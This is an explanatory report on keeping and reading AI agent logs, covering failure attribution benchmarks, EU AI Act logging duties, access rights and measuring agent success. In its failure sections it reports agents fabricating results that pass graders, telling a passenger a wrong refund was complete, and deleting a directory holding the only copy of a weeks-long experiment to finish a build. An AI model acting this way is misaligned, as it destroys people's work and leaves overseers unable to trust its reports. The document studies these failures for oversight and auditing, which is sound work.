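A log detailed enough for an auditor contains names, travel plans and payment details. OpenTelemetry recommends that companies with sensitive or bulky data store it separately and put only a reference to it in the log, so engineers can see which tools ran without seeing passengers' messages.

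The Flight Recorder also separates content from the log and can encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand needs only three keys and can't use them to work out the others. But the software derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example by court order, can read the whole batch. Deleting a single event's key doesn't make the event unreadable either, because the operator can derive the key again from the batch key.

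Deleting an entry that contains personal data would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its hashes from a fingerprint of the content and the decision, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure. The chain still passes verification, and an auditor can still prove that the system allowed or refused a particular call, but can't recover the erased content. A company therefore has to keep the content for at least as long as it expects disputes, and the law may set minimum and maximum retention periods.

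Logs of long runs can take up a lot of storage because a harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 20 steps adds one message, a log that saves every request in full contains 210 messages, only 20 of which are unique. Inspect now stores repeated messages once, which can greatly reduce log size, according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*.

Keeping an outside record takes additional storage. In the main test by Dai and colleagues, the record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it was used to check. It took up 2.78 times as much space because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire log file at every step and the researchers kept every version.

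## Reconstructing failures from logs

An investigator who has a complete and unaltered log still has to work out why the run failed. This task, called failure attribution, involves identifying the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Annotators hired for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models find errors in logs, needed 30 to 40 minutes per log. At that rate, one person would need about 500 to 670 hours to read the logs of a thousand failed runs.

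### Choosing runs and defining a failure

Investigators read a sample of the logs. In Inspect's logs, they can find the failed attempts by score and open only the messages and events from those attempts. The choice shouldn't depend on how interesting a log looks. *PrefixGuard* (2026) drew 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks, using a fixed ordering of the run identifiers that was unrelated to the logs' content.

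Equal samples make benchmarks easy to compare, but an overall rate for a fault would have to weight each benchmark by its number of failed runs. TerminalBench supplied 2,318 of the 3,946 failed runs, or 59%, but only a quarter of the sample. The reviewers also couldn't assess 147 of the 500 sampled logs. If they had found a fault in 100 runs, that would be 20% of the sample but 28% of the runs they could assess.

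Some failures aren't the agent's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the grader and the environment before they blame the agent. They can rerun the same work with one thing changed, such as the harness, and see whether it still fails. If the evidence fits several causes, the right verdict is "unresolved".

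The investigator also needs a definition of an error that different readers will apply the same way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as a step that is a decision and not just a lookup, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any route that could still solve the task. Under this definition, an airline's agent that refunds the card listed in the booking has made no error if the listing later turns out to be out of date.

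To find out whether a definition works, researchers have two people label the same logs independently and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose two reviewers read 100 failed runs, each marks 20 of them as "skipped a required check", and they agree on 90 runs. If each had picked 20 runs at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

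κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Rahman and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. The researchers then used a language model to sort the mistakes into types and compared its classifications with another model's. Agreement was fairly good on which of ten broad families a mistake belonged to (0.66) but poor on the exact type (0.30). A finding that planning errors are common is therefore more trustworthy than a count of one particular kind of planning error.

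Several studies build on MAST, a 2025 set of 14 failure types for teams of agents. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Three annotators using MAST reached an agreement of κ = 0.88, though on only 15 logs. In 2026, *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model. Inadequate checking was still common on SWE-bench, and agents often ignored the advice when they had not decided for themselves when to consult.

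MAST's failure categories don't suit every system. They were developed on agents that shared a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each hold private information. Some of MAST's categories, such as losing the conversation history, had no counterpart there. The paper also found failures that MAST doesn't include, such as a team never discovering that one of its members could do the job.

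### Where an error appears and where it began

An error often becomes visible long after the agent made it. In one invented run, the $412 fare from the refund example covers two passengers at $206 each.

| Step | What the log shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the policy: full refund, supervisor needed above $300 | Correct |
| 2 | It opens the booking: two passengers, $206 each, $412 paid | Correct |
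| 3 | It writes a note: "Refund due: $206" | Wrong, this is one passenger's fare |
| 4 | It compares $206 with the $300 limit and doesn't ask the supervisor | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | It refunds $206 | Follows from step 3 |
| 6 | It compares the payment with its note and finds that they match | Can't reveal the error, since both figures come from step 3 |
| 7 | It tells the passenger that the full refund is on its way | False |

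The failure began at step 3, where the agent wrote $206 instead of $412. The grader reports the wrong amount in the database, which points to step 5, and a compliance officer would notice the missing approval at step 4. But both steps would be right for a $206 refund, so a better payment tool or a stricter approval rule would not have helped. If the agent had written $412 at step 3, the same procedure would have led it to ask the supervisor and pay the right amount.

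*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run with the same pattern. A team of agents was planning a trip, and the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as two-night totals. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Across the benchmark's 1,140 failed runs, the error that caused the failure came a median of 48 steps before the end. In 28.4% of the runs, more than 100 steps followed it.

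Zhang and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. If one agent gives another a wrong instruction and the other carries it out faithfully, the cause is the instruction. A developer who looked only at the final action would change the wrong agent.

Counting errors by type can mislead developers about what caused a failure. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 errors. Invalid actions were the most common, but most resulted from earlier errors. The errors that started failures were mainly in reasoning and planning. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

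After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback, such as error messages. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice a mistake but lacked the feedback they needed to recover.

### How often models find the cause

People can't read every log, so researchers have tested whether language models can read them instead. Who&When (2025) contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. A model has to identify the agent responsible and the earliest step whose error led to the failure. The logs average 9 steps in one part of the dataset and 29 in the other.

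In 2025, even large models did poorly at reconstructing failures from logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models in October.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
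| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply that the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With 28 logs, the margin of error on Opus 4.8's 39.3% is about 18 points, so the ranking isn't very reliable. The gap between identifying the right agent and identifying the right step is more informative. Opus 5 named the right agent in most of the long logs but the right step in only about a third, so a developer would still have to search much of the log.

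TRAIL sets a broader task, in which the model must find and classify every error in a log. Its 148 logs come from agents working on GAIA and SWE-bench tasks, and annotators marked 841 errors in them. The researchers helped provoke some of these errors by giving the SWE-bench agent extra rules, such as limits on output length. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of 18% of errors in the GAIA logs and 5% in the SWE-bench logs.

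The length of the logs was one reason for those scores. The SWE-bench logs averaged over 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models. *SAFARI* gets around this limit by giving the model tools to search a log and read it in parts, and a memory to store what it finds.

Newer tests use longer runs with errors that arose naturally. Rahman and colleagues released one such test, TRAVERSE, and tried six models on it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

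| Test | Average steps per log | What the model must find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE, software | about 28 | The first mistake | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | about 33 | The first mistake | 32.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | The earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 24.1% |

On the full LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the step that caused the failure in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log. The best existing method raised this to 13.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' method raised it to 24.1%. Their method first has the model summarise sections of the log and pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, together with any instructions that led to them, and checks whether the error was already in the instructions. The method also named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the most common role for each type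 of task would have been right in 40.3%. Zhang and colleagues ran the full benchmark only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the strongest models might do better.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be steps that a careful person would also have chosen. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA log, they chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and dropped ambiguous cases, so the final labels are better than any single annotator's, but some logs may still have more than one reasonable answer.

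*Who&When Pro* avoids such disputes by creating the failures. Its software replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure, so nobody has to guess the cause. This produced 12,326 failed runs, but Zhang and colleagues found that they average only 7.5 steps. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

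Another problem is that earlier tests kept what the agents wrote but left out the inputs and context a developer would use, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. In the refund example, a model would see the note "Refund due: $206" but not the booking entry. Low scores on those tests therefore understate what a model could do with a full log.

### Convincing explanations of the wrong cause

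A model's explanation of a failure can cite real evidence and still be wrong about the cause. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 failed runs by agents that work from images, such as screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Codex harness, did best at diagnosing them. On scales from 0 to 100, it scored 75.7 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence, but 39.3 for locating the original error and 35.6 for identifying its type.

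GPT-5.6 Sol did even worse at tracing how the error had spread. Its accounts scored 84.9 for consistency with the log, but only 15.0 for identifying the right events and 2.9 for linking them correctly. The 84.9 may be too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol also helped judge consistency. Someone who only checks whether the quoted evidence exists would accept many of these wrong diagnoses.

Even a correct diagnosis may not help an agent much. Zhao and colleagues gave five models diagnoses prepared by people and measured how often the models recovered from the failure. When given only the error's location and type, the models recovered in 30.9% of cases. Adding the evidence and an account of how the error spread raised this to 31.9%. The gain was larger, about 2.5 points, for failures that nobody could diagnose without the images.

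*MAESTRO* (2026) found that models disagreed about a failure's cause even with identical inputs and definitions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining several automated readings of a log doesn't by itself make the result reliable, and recommends storing a model's proposed cause separately from the cause a person has approved. For minor failures, the model's tentative label may be enough.

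Training a model specifically to find mistakes looks more promising. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labelled runs, and it located the first mistake in a run better than the six much larger models. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent, which raised the agent's success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

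### The agent's own account

The closing message is the easiest part of a log to read, but an agent can only report the mistakes it has noticed. Rahman and colleagues studied runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% of them the agent never detected it. An agent that misses its mistake could write a false report without intending to deceive, as with the message to the passenger at step 7. *MAESTRO* reports that failed runs often finish without producing any error, so the environment may not reveal the problem either.

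Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that made up a result instead of computing it and still passed the grader. They found a recurring group of agents that fabricated success in this way. An investigator should therefore look for evidence of the computation, such as the command that ran it and its output, before accepting the reported result.

Visible reasoning can show what an agent believed, but not whether the belief was true. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent filling in a reimbursement form recorded grade A in its reasoning at step 26, although the worksheet on its screen showed grade B. It then applied an allowance of 100% instead of 80% at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83. The later steps are consistent with the reasoning, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by checking the screenshot.

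To test how much such images matter, the researchers removed all of them from the logs and had GPT-5.6 Sol diagnose the failures again. Its score for identifying the type of error fell by 6.7 points on runs where an image was necessary evidence and hardly changed on the others. A company that discards screenshots to save space will be unable to diagnose some failures.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out information that the model has. Zheng and colleagues asked small open models to find the step that caused a failure, and separately trained a simple classifier to identify that step from the models' internal activity. For one Qwen model on short logs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's best written answers were right 14.3% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled logs from the same benchmark, but the result still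 suggests that the model's internal activity contains information missing from its written answers.

Logs may contain less of an agent's reasoning in future. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When a log contains no reasoning, investigators have to rely on the tool calls, their results and the changes they made, which may not show why the agent chose one action over another.

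### A deleted experiment

Success rates can hide serious damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent was building a software project when it hit the error "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the build, and the grader marked the task as solved. The directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The run came from a benchmark, so the loss was presumably confined to a test environment, but the same action on a company's server could have done serious harm.

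Rahman and colleagues store each step of a run as a thought, an action and the environment's response. An investigator can use this record to establish that the disk was full and that the agent issued the deletion to free space. The order of the steps also shows that the disk error prompted the deletion. Each step looked reasonable on its own, so a reader who checked them one at a time might have missed the problem.

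Bindschaedler and colleagues write that when an agent deletes a production database, an investigation has to establish which command ran, which rule check evaluated it, and whether a person approved it. Of these, the record of the deleted experiment shows only the command, because it has no separate fields for rule checks or approvals. The agent's stated reason can't show whether the agent was allowed to delete files outside its own project. To determine that, an investigator would need the permissions in force at the time and the instructions of whoever set up the machine.

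## Rules on keeping logs and access to them

Investigators can use only the records that someone has kept and is willing or obliged to hand over. For most agents, the company that runs them still decides whether to keep records and whether to share them. The European Union's AI Act, probably the most detailed law on the subject, requires logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but those duties don't start until December 2027.

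### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act classifies systems by their use, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it acts autonomously. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applications is normally high-risk because it is used in employment. The airline's refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so the Act would not require the airline to log refunds.

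A system with a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Its developer has to document that judgement, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

The duties were to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. Some guides still show the old date, including the page for Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

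Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could keep using a recruitment agent from 2026 without the required logs as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption may not last long, since developers often replace the model inside an agent, but the amended article doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

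The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies used to classify the organisations qualified to assess AI systems, but this listing creates no extra duties for agents.

### What the company must record and keep

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 covers how the provider designs the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use.

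The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has no such list and must decide for itself whether the CV text the agent read, a blocked tool call or a recruiter's approval is a relevant event.

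Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both apply only to logs under the company's control. Either the developer or the employer probably holds the recruitment agent's log, depending on whose computers the agent runs on. A cloud host or the company that supplies the model may hold other parts of the record. Article 25 requires the provider and such suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, so a careful provider could use that contract to get access to those parts.

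Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period, and banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. If a job applicant challenges a rejection after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or an outside copy that would reveal alterations.

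### The standards are still incomplete

Two technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1, the European standard that builds on it. Once the EU formally recognises such a European standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The British version of the European draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the international standard a 2026 publication number but still lists the European edition as a final draft.

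*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, the system would make log entries during routine operation, during automated checks and when a person intervenes. Much of the required content concerns errors: their severity, what the system retried, whether it warned the user and how it recovered. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

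These entries are useful when a system breaks down. But when an agent skips a required approval, there is no error code or human intervention to record, so the omission would appear in the log only if the provider had chosen to record approvals as part of routine operation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more broadly that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

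The European Commission also still has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26. One purpose of the logs is to help monitor systems after sale, and the Commission's template for that monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties begin.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a related concept paper on agents' identities and permissions, NIST asks how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to trace each action back to a person who authorised it. Both questions matter to auditors, but the paper is an early step towards practical guidance, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary.

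### Dividing the work between companies

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, has a companion report on managing agents. The report makes agent developers responsible for building the logging system and giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The logs should capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. The report makes deployers responsible for adapting the logging to their own operations, protecting the logs from tampering and setting up alerts.

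The companion report makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among several agents, responsible for keeping their logs coherent. Suppose the airline's booking agent passes a refund request to an agent at a payment company. Each company may have a complete log, but if they use different case numbers, nobody can easily match the request to the payment. The operator would have to make sure both logs carry a common identifier.

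This guidance is more specific than the AI Act about who does the work, but it carries no penalties. It also does not cover cases where two companies' agents deal with each other directly and no third party coordinates them.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for the records to also cover changes to an agent's rules and memory, and the ways a person can override it. The paper proposes a framework modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and car safety. If that framework included logging, an agent that controls a power grid would presumably need far better records than one that books meetings.

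### What a stockbroker has to record

Record-keeping duties can be specific, as they are in US securities law. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists what a broker must write down about each customer order, and Rule 17a-4 covers how the broker keeps those records.

| Question | US broker's order record | EU high-risk AI log |
|---|---|---|
| Which details? | Terms, account, times, price, and the people who handled the order | "Relevant" events, with a list only for remote biometric identification |
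| Does it include actions that never went through? | Yes | Not specified |
| For how long? | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place | At least six months |
| What about later changes? | Storage that prevents them, or a trail complete enough to recreate the original | Not specified |
| In what form does the regulator get it? | Readable by people and reasonably usable by software | Not specified |

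The SEC also requires a broker with electronic records to designate a senior executive or an outside firm that has independent access to them and has promised in writing to supply them to regulators. The requirement is meant for cases where the broker can't or won't cooperate.

A single list of log fields works for share orders because they resemble one another, but it would fit few of the systems covered by the AI Act well, since they range from exam marking to medical devices. Agents that act through tool calls have more in common, so a short list like the Flight Recorder's eight items could cover them without setting requirements for the rest of the system. The broker's rule includes orders that nobody executed, so a similar rule for agents would also cover a blocked refund attempt.

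### What agent developers disclose

Outsiders often can't tell what an agent's log contains. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. For many agents sold to businesses, they could not establish whether customers can monitor the individual steps of a run. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit.

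Developers were no more open about testing. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no testing by outsiders for 23. Some developers may keep good logs and test results without describing them in public, so the index measures openness more than practice. Buyers comparing products from public information face the same problem, and would benefit from asking for a sample log before signing a contract.

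### Who can see the log

A rejected job applicant has a right to know that a high-risk system helped make the decision, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role, but neither right includes access to the log. The applicant can request a copy of their own personal data under general data protection law, and that copy may include parts of the log. The access of the employer that bought the agent depends mainly on the product and the contract. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of the agent's actions so that they can check its work afterwards without approving every step.

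Regulators have much stronger rights. Under Article 21, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider must give them access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. In the Omnibus, the European Union also gave its AI Office direct supervision of most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. A retention order is useful only if the office learns of the problem before the company deletes the log. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission investigating the recruitment agent, can obtain documents through the regulator.

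The AI Act doesn't provide for an independent accident investigator. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider first and then the authorities, and Article 73 requires the provider to investigate its own system. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. In aviation, a separate public body takes charge of the flight recorder and investigates to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. An agent's operator might speak more freely to such a body than to a regulator that can fine it.

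Independent researchers have no right to the logs under these articles. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an expert probably couldn't reuse the logs in a study. The EU's Digital Services Act does let approved researchers apply for internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society.

### Whether more people should have access

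The main argument for wider access is that the company holding a log may have no reason to look for certain problems, or may prefer not to find them. Outsiders could check SWE-bench's published runs for copied fixes, but they can't do the same with a company's private logs. Each customer also sees only the agent's failures in its own work. If an agent wrongly rejects a few job applicants at each of a hundred employers, the pattern may be visible only to someone who can compare the employers' logs.

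Giving researchers access to logs raises a serious privacy objection, because the people whose details appear in them never agreed to it. Removing names doesn't fully protect these people, since a job history can still identify someone. Keeping logs longer for investigators also increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

Companies object that logs expose trade secrets, such as their instructions to the agent, the design of their tools and sometimes the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Google's guidance on agents warns that logs can become targets for attackers because they hold sensitive inputs and tool settings. People could also learn how to get past a safeguard from a log that shows an agent doing it.

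These objections are strong against publishing logs in full, but much weaker against letting a few people read them under supervision. The AI Act already requires regulators to keep what they obtain confidential, and the draft ISO standard that VDE describes would allow access by authorised third parties that can store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. Approved researchers could work under similar conditions, on the company's premises if necessary, and publish counts and anonymised cases. Redactions can be legitimate, and METR's assessment of Anthropic contains some. But readers can't judge what is missing, so somebody other than the company should decide what to leave out of the published findings.

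Trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse customers the record of what an agent did on their behalf. In the refund example, the amount, the card, the time and the approval would be enough to settle the passenger's dispute. The airline could supply these without revealing how its agent works, what instructions it was given or other customers' data.

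## Measuring success in real use

Once an airline's refund agent starts dealing with real passengers, nobody has worked out in advance which of the day's 1,000 conversations should end in a refund, and doing so afterwards would mean repeating the agent's work. The airline can still estimate how often the agent succeeds by using its logs and what people did during and after each conversation. It can count how often staff stepped in, rejected the result or corrected it later, and how often passengers complained. It can also have a language model read each log and rate the outcome.

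### What each sign of success misses

| Sign of success | A failure it misses | A success it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No employee stepped in | A wrong refund that nobody was watching | A correct refund after an employee confirmed one detail |
| The supervisor accepted the result | An error the supervisor overlooked | A correct refund the supervisor rejected out of caution |
| Nobody reversed or repaired it later | An error nobody has found yet | A correct refund that staff reversed because the passenger took another flight |
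| The passenger didn't complain | An overpayment, or a passenger who gave up | A correct refusal that annoyed the passenger |
| A model rated the log as a success | An error that doesn't show in the log | Correct work by an unusual route |

The first four signs depend on somebody paying attention, so an agent can seem to improve simply because people check it less.

Intervention rates are also hard to compare between users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had probably stopped checking every step and intervened only when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask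 a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the rate depends heavily on whether a company counts those questions as interventions.

Reversals take time to appear. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised 14 others that day and fixed more later in the month. A count of successes on the first evening would have included the three withdrawn manuscripts. For the same reason, a company that compares October's work with March's should allow the same period for errors to appear in both, say 30 days.

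A rating by a model is the only one of these signs that a company can get for every log without waiting. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude was. One weakness is that Claude is judging its own work. Another is that a transcript usually ends before anyone has used the result. If a user thanks the agent for a spreadsheet and finds a broken formula the next morning, the transcript still shows a satisfied user.

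### How OpenAI rates its researchers' agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, about the coding agents its research staff use. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained the method. An AI agent acting as a classifier judges whether the coding agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counts only tasks whose real outcome it can determine, and leaves out any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

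In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Delegated work | Period | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | October | 46% |
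| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference and serving) | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

So even in October, more than half the time a researcher delegated half a morning's work, they had to step in or didn't get a successful result.

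Unaided success is a strict standard. In the September report, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so the unaided success rate on these tasks was less than half the overall rate. The unaided rate matters more to researchers who mind being interrupted. If a single correction in an eight-hour task takes two minutes, the researcher still saves most of a day.

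The missing outcomes could matter more. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can establish the outcome of only 50, and 23 of those succeeded. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 23% to 73%. The true rate is probably not at either extreme, but tasks with a clear outcome, such as a script that either runs or crashes, may well be easier for agents than tasks whose result somebody has to interpret.

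Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. People who could still ask a colleague seem to have found the agents good enough, at least for fixing broken experiments.

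The usage figures are much weaker evidence of success, because an agent that fails and tries again adds to them. By October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI, and the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This shows how much researchers value the agents, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence. METR's earlier research had found that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

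### When users choose the tasks

OpenAI warns that better agents may not explain the whole rise, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This problem affects every success rate from real use, because users choose the tasks, whereas the tester chooses them on a benchmark.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones. If a share *s* of the delegated tasks is easy,

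overall success rate = 80% × *s* + 35% × (1 − *s*)

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the rate is 57.5%. If users delegate four easy tasks for each hard one, *s* is 0.8 and the same agent's rate is 71%.

The rate can also fall when the agent gets better. Say a new version succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, and users who notice the improvement start to delegate equal numbers of each. The overall rate drops from 71% to 65%, and a manager who watched only that number might go back to the old version.

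A company can correct for this by calculating success separately for each kind of task and then weighting those kinds the same way in every period. When OpenAI's two time bands are weighted equally, unaided success rises from 18% in March to 40.5% in October, an increase that a shift between the bands can't have caused.

A change in the mix of tasks within a time band could still explain the rise in success. The success rate for monitoring training runs is 54 points higher than for writing serving code, and tasks of both kinds could take a person three hours. If the 2–4 hour band contained only these two kinds of work, moving from all serving code to 39% monitoring would raise success from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real band contains many other kinds of work, and a shift that large seems unlikely to be the full explanation. But to rule it out, a company would have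 to sort the tasks within each band by kind of work.

Users improve as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes an analysis of a million conversations from February 2026, in which people who had used Claude longer got better results. They may write clearer requests or have learned which ones to avoid. If a company rolls out an agent in January, the agent's success rate will therefore probably rise by June even if nobody updates the model.

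An experiment can remove participants' choice of task and model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group had after eight hours, which makes the Fable 5 group 1.8 times as fast.

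This pilot used a single task and compared two models with each other, not with working unaided. It also removed the choice of what to delegate, which is part of using an agent well. A team that has learned to send its agent mostly easy tasks does get 71% of them done, and that is the right figure for planning the team's work, but not for deciding which model is better.

### Success on tasks, share of the work and speed of progress

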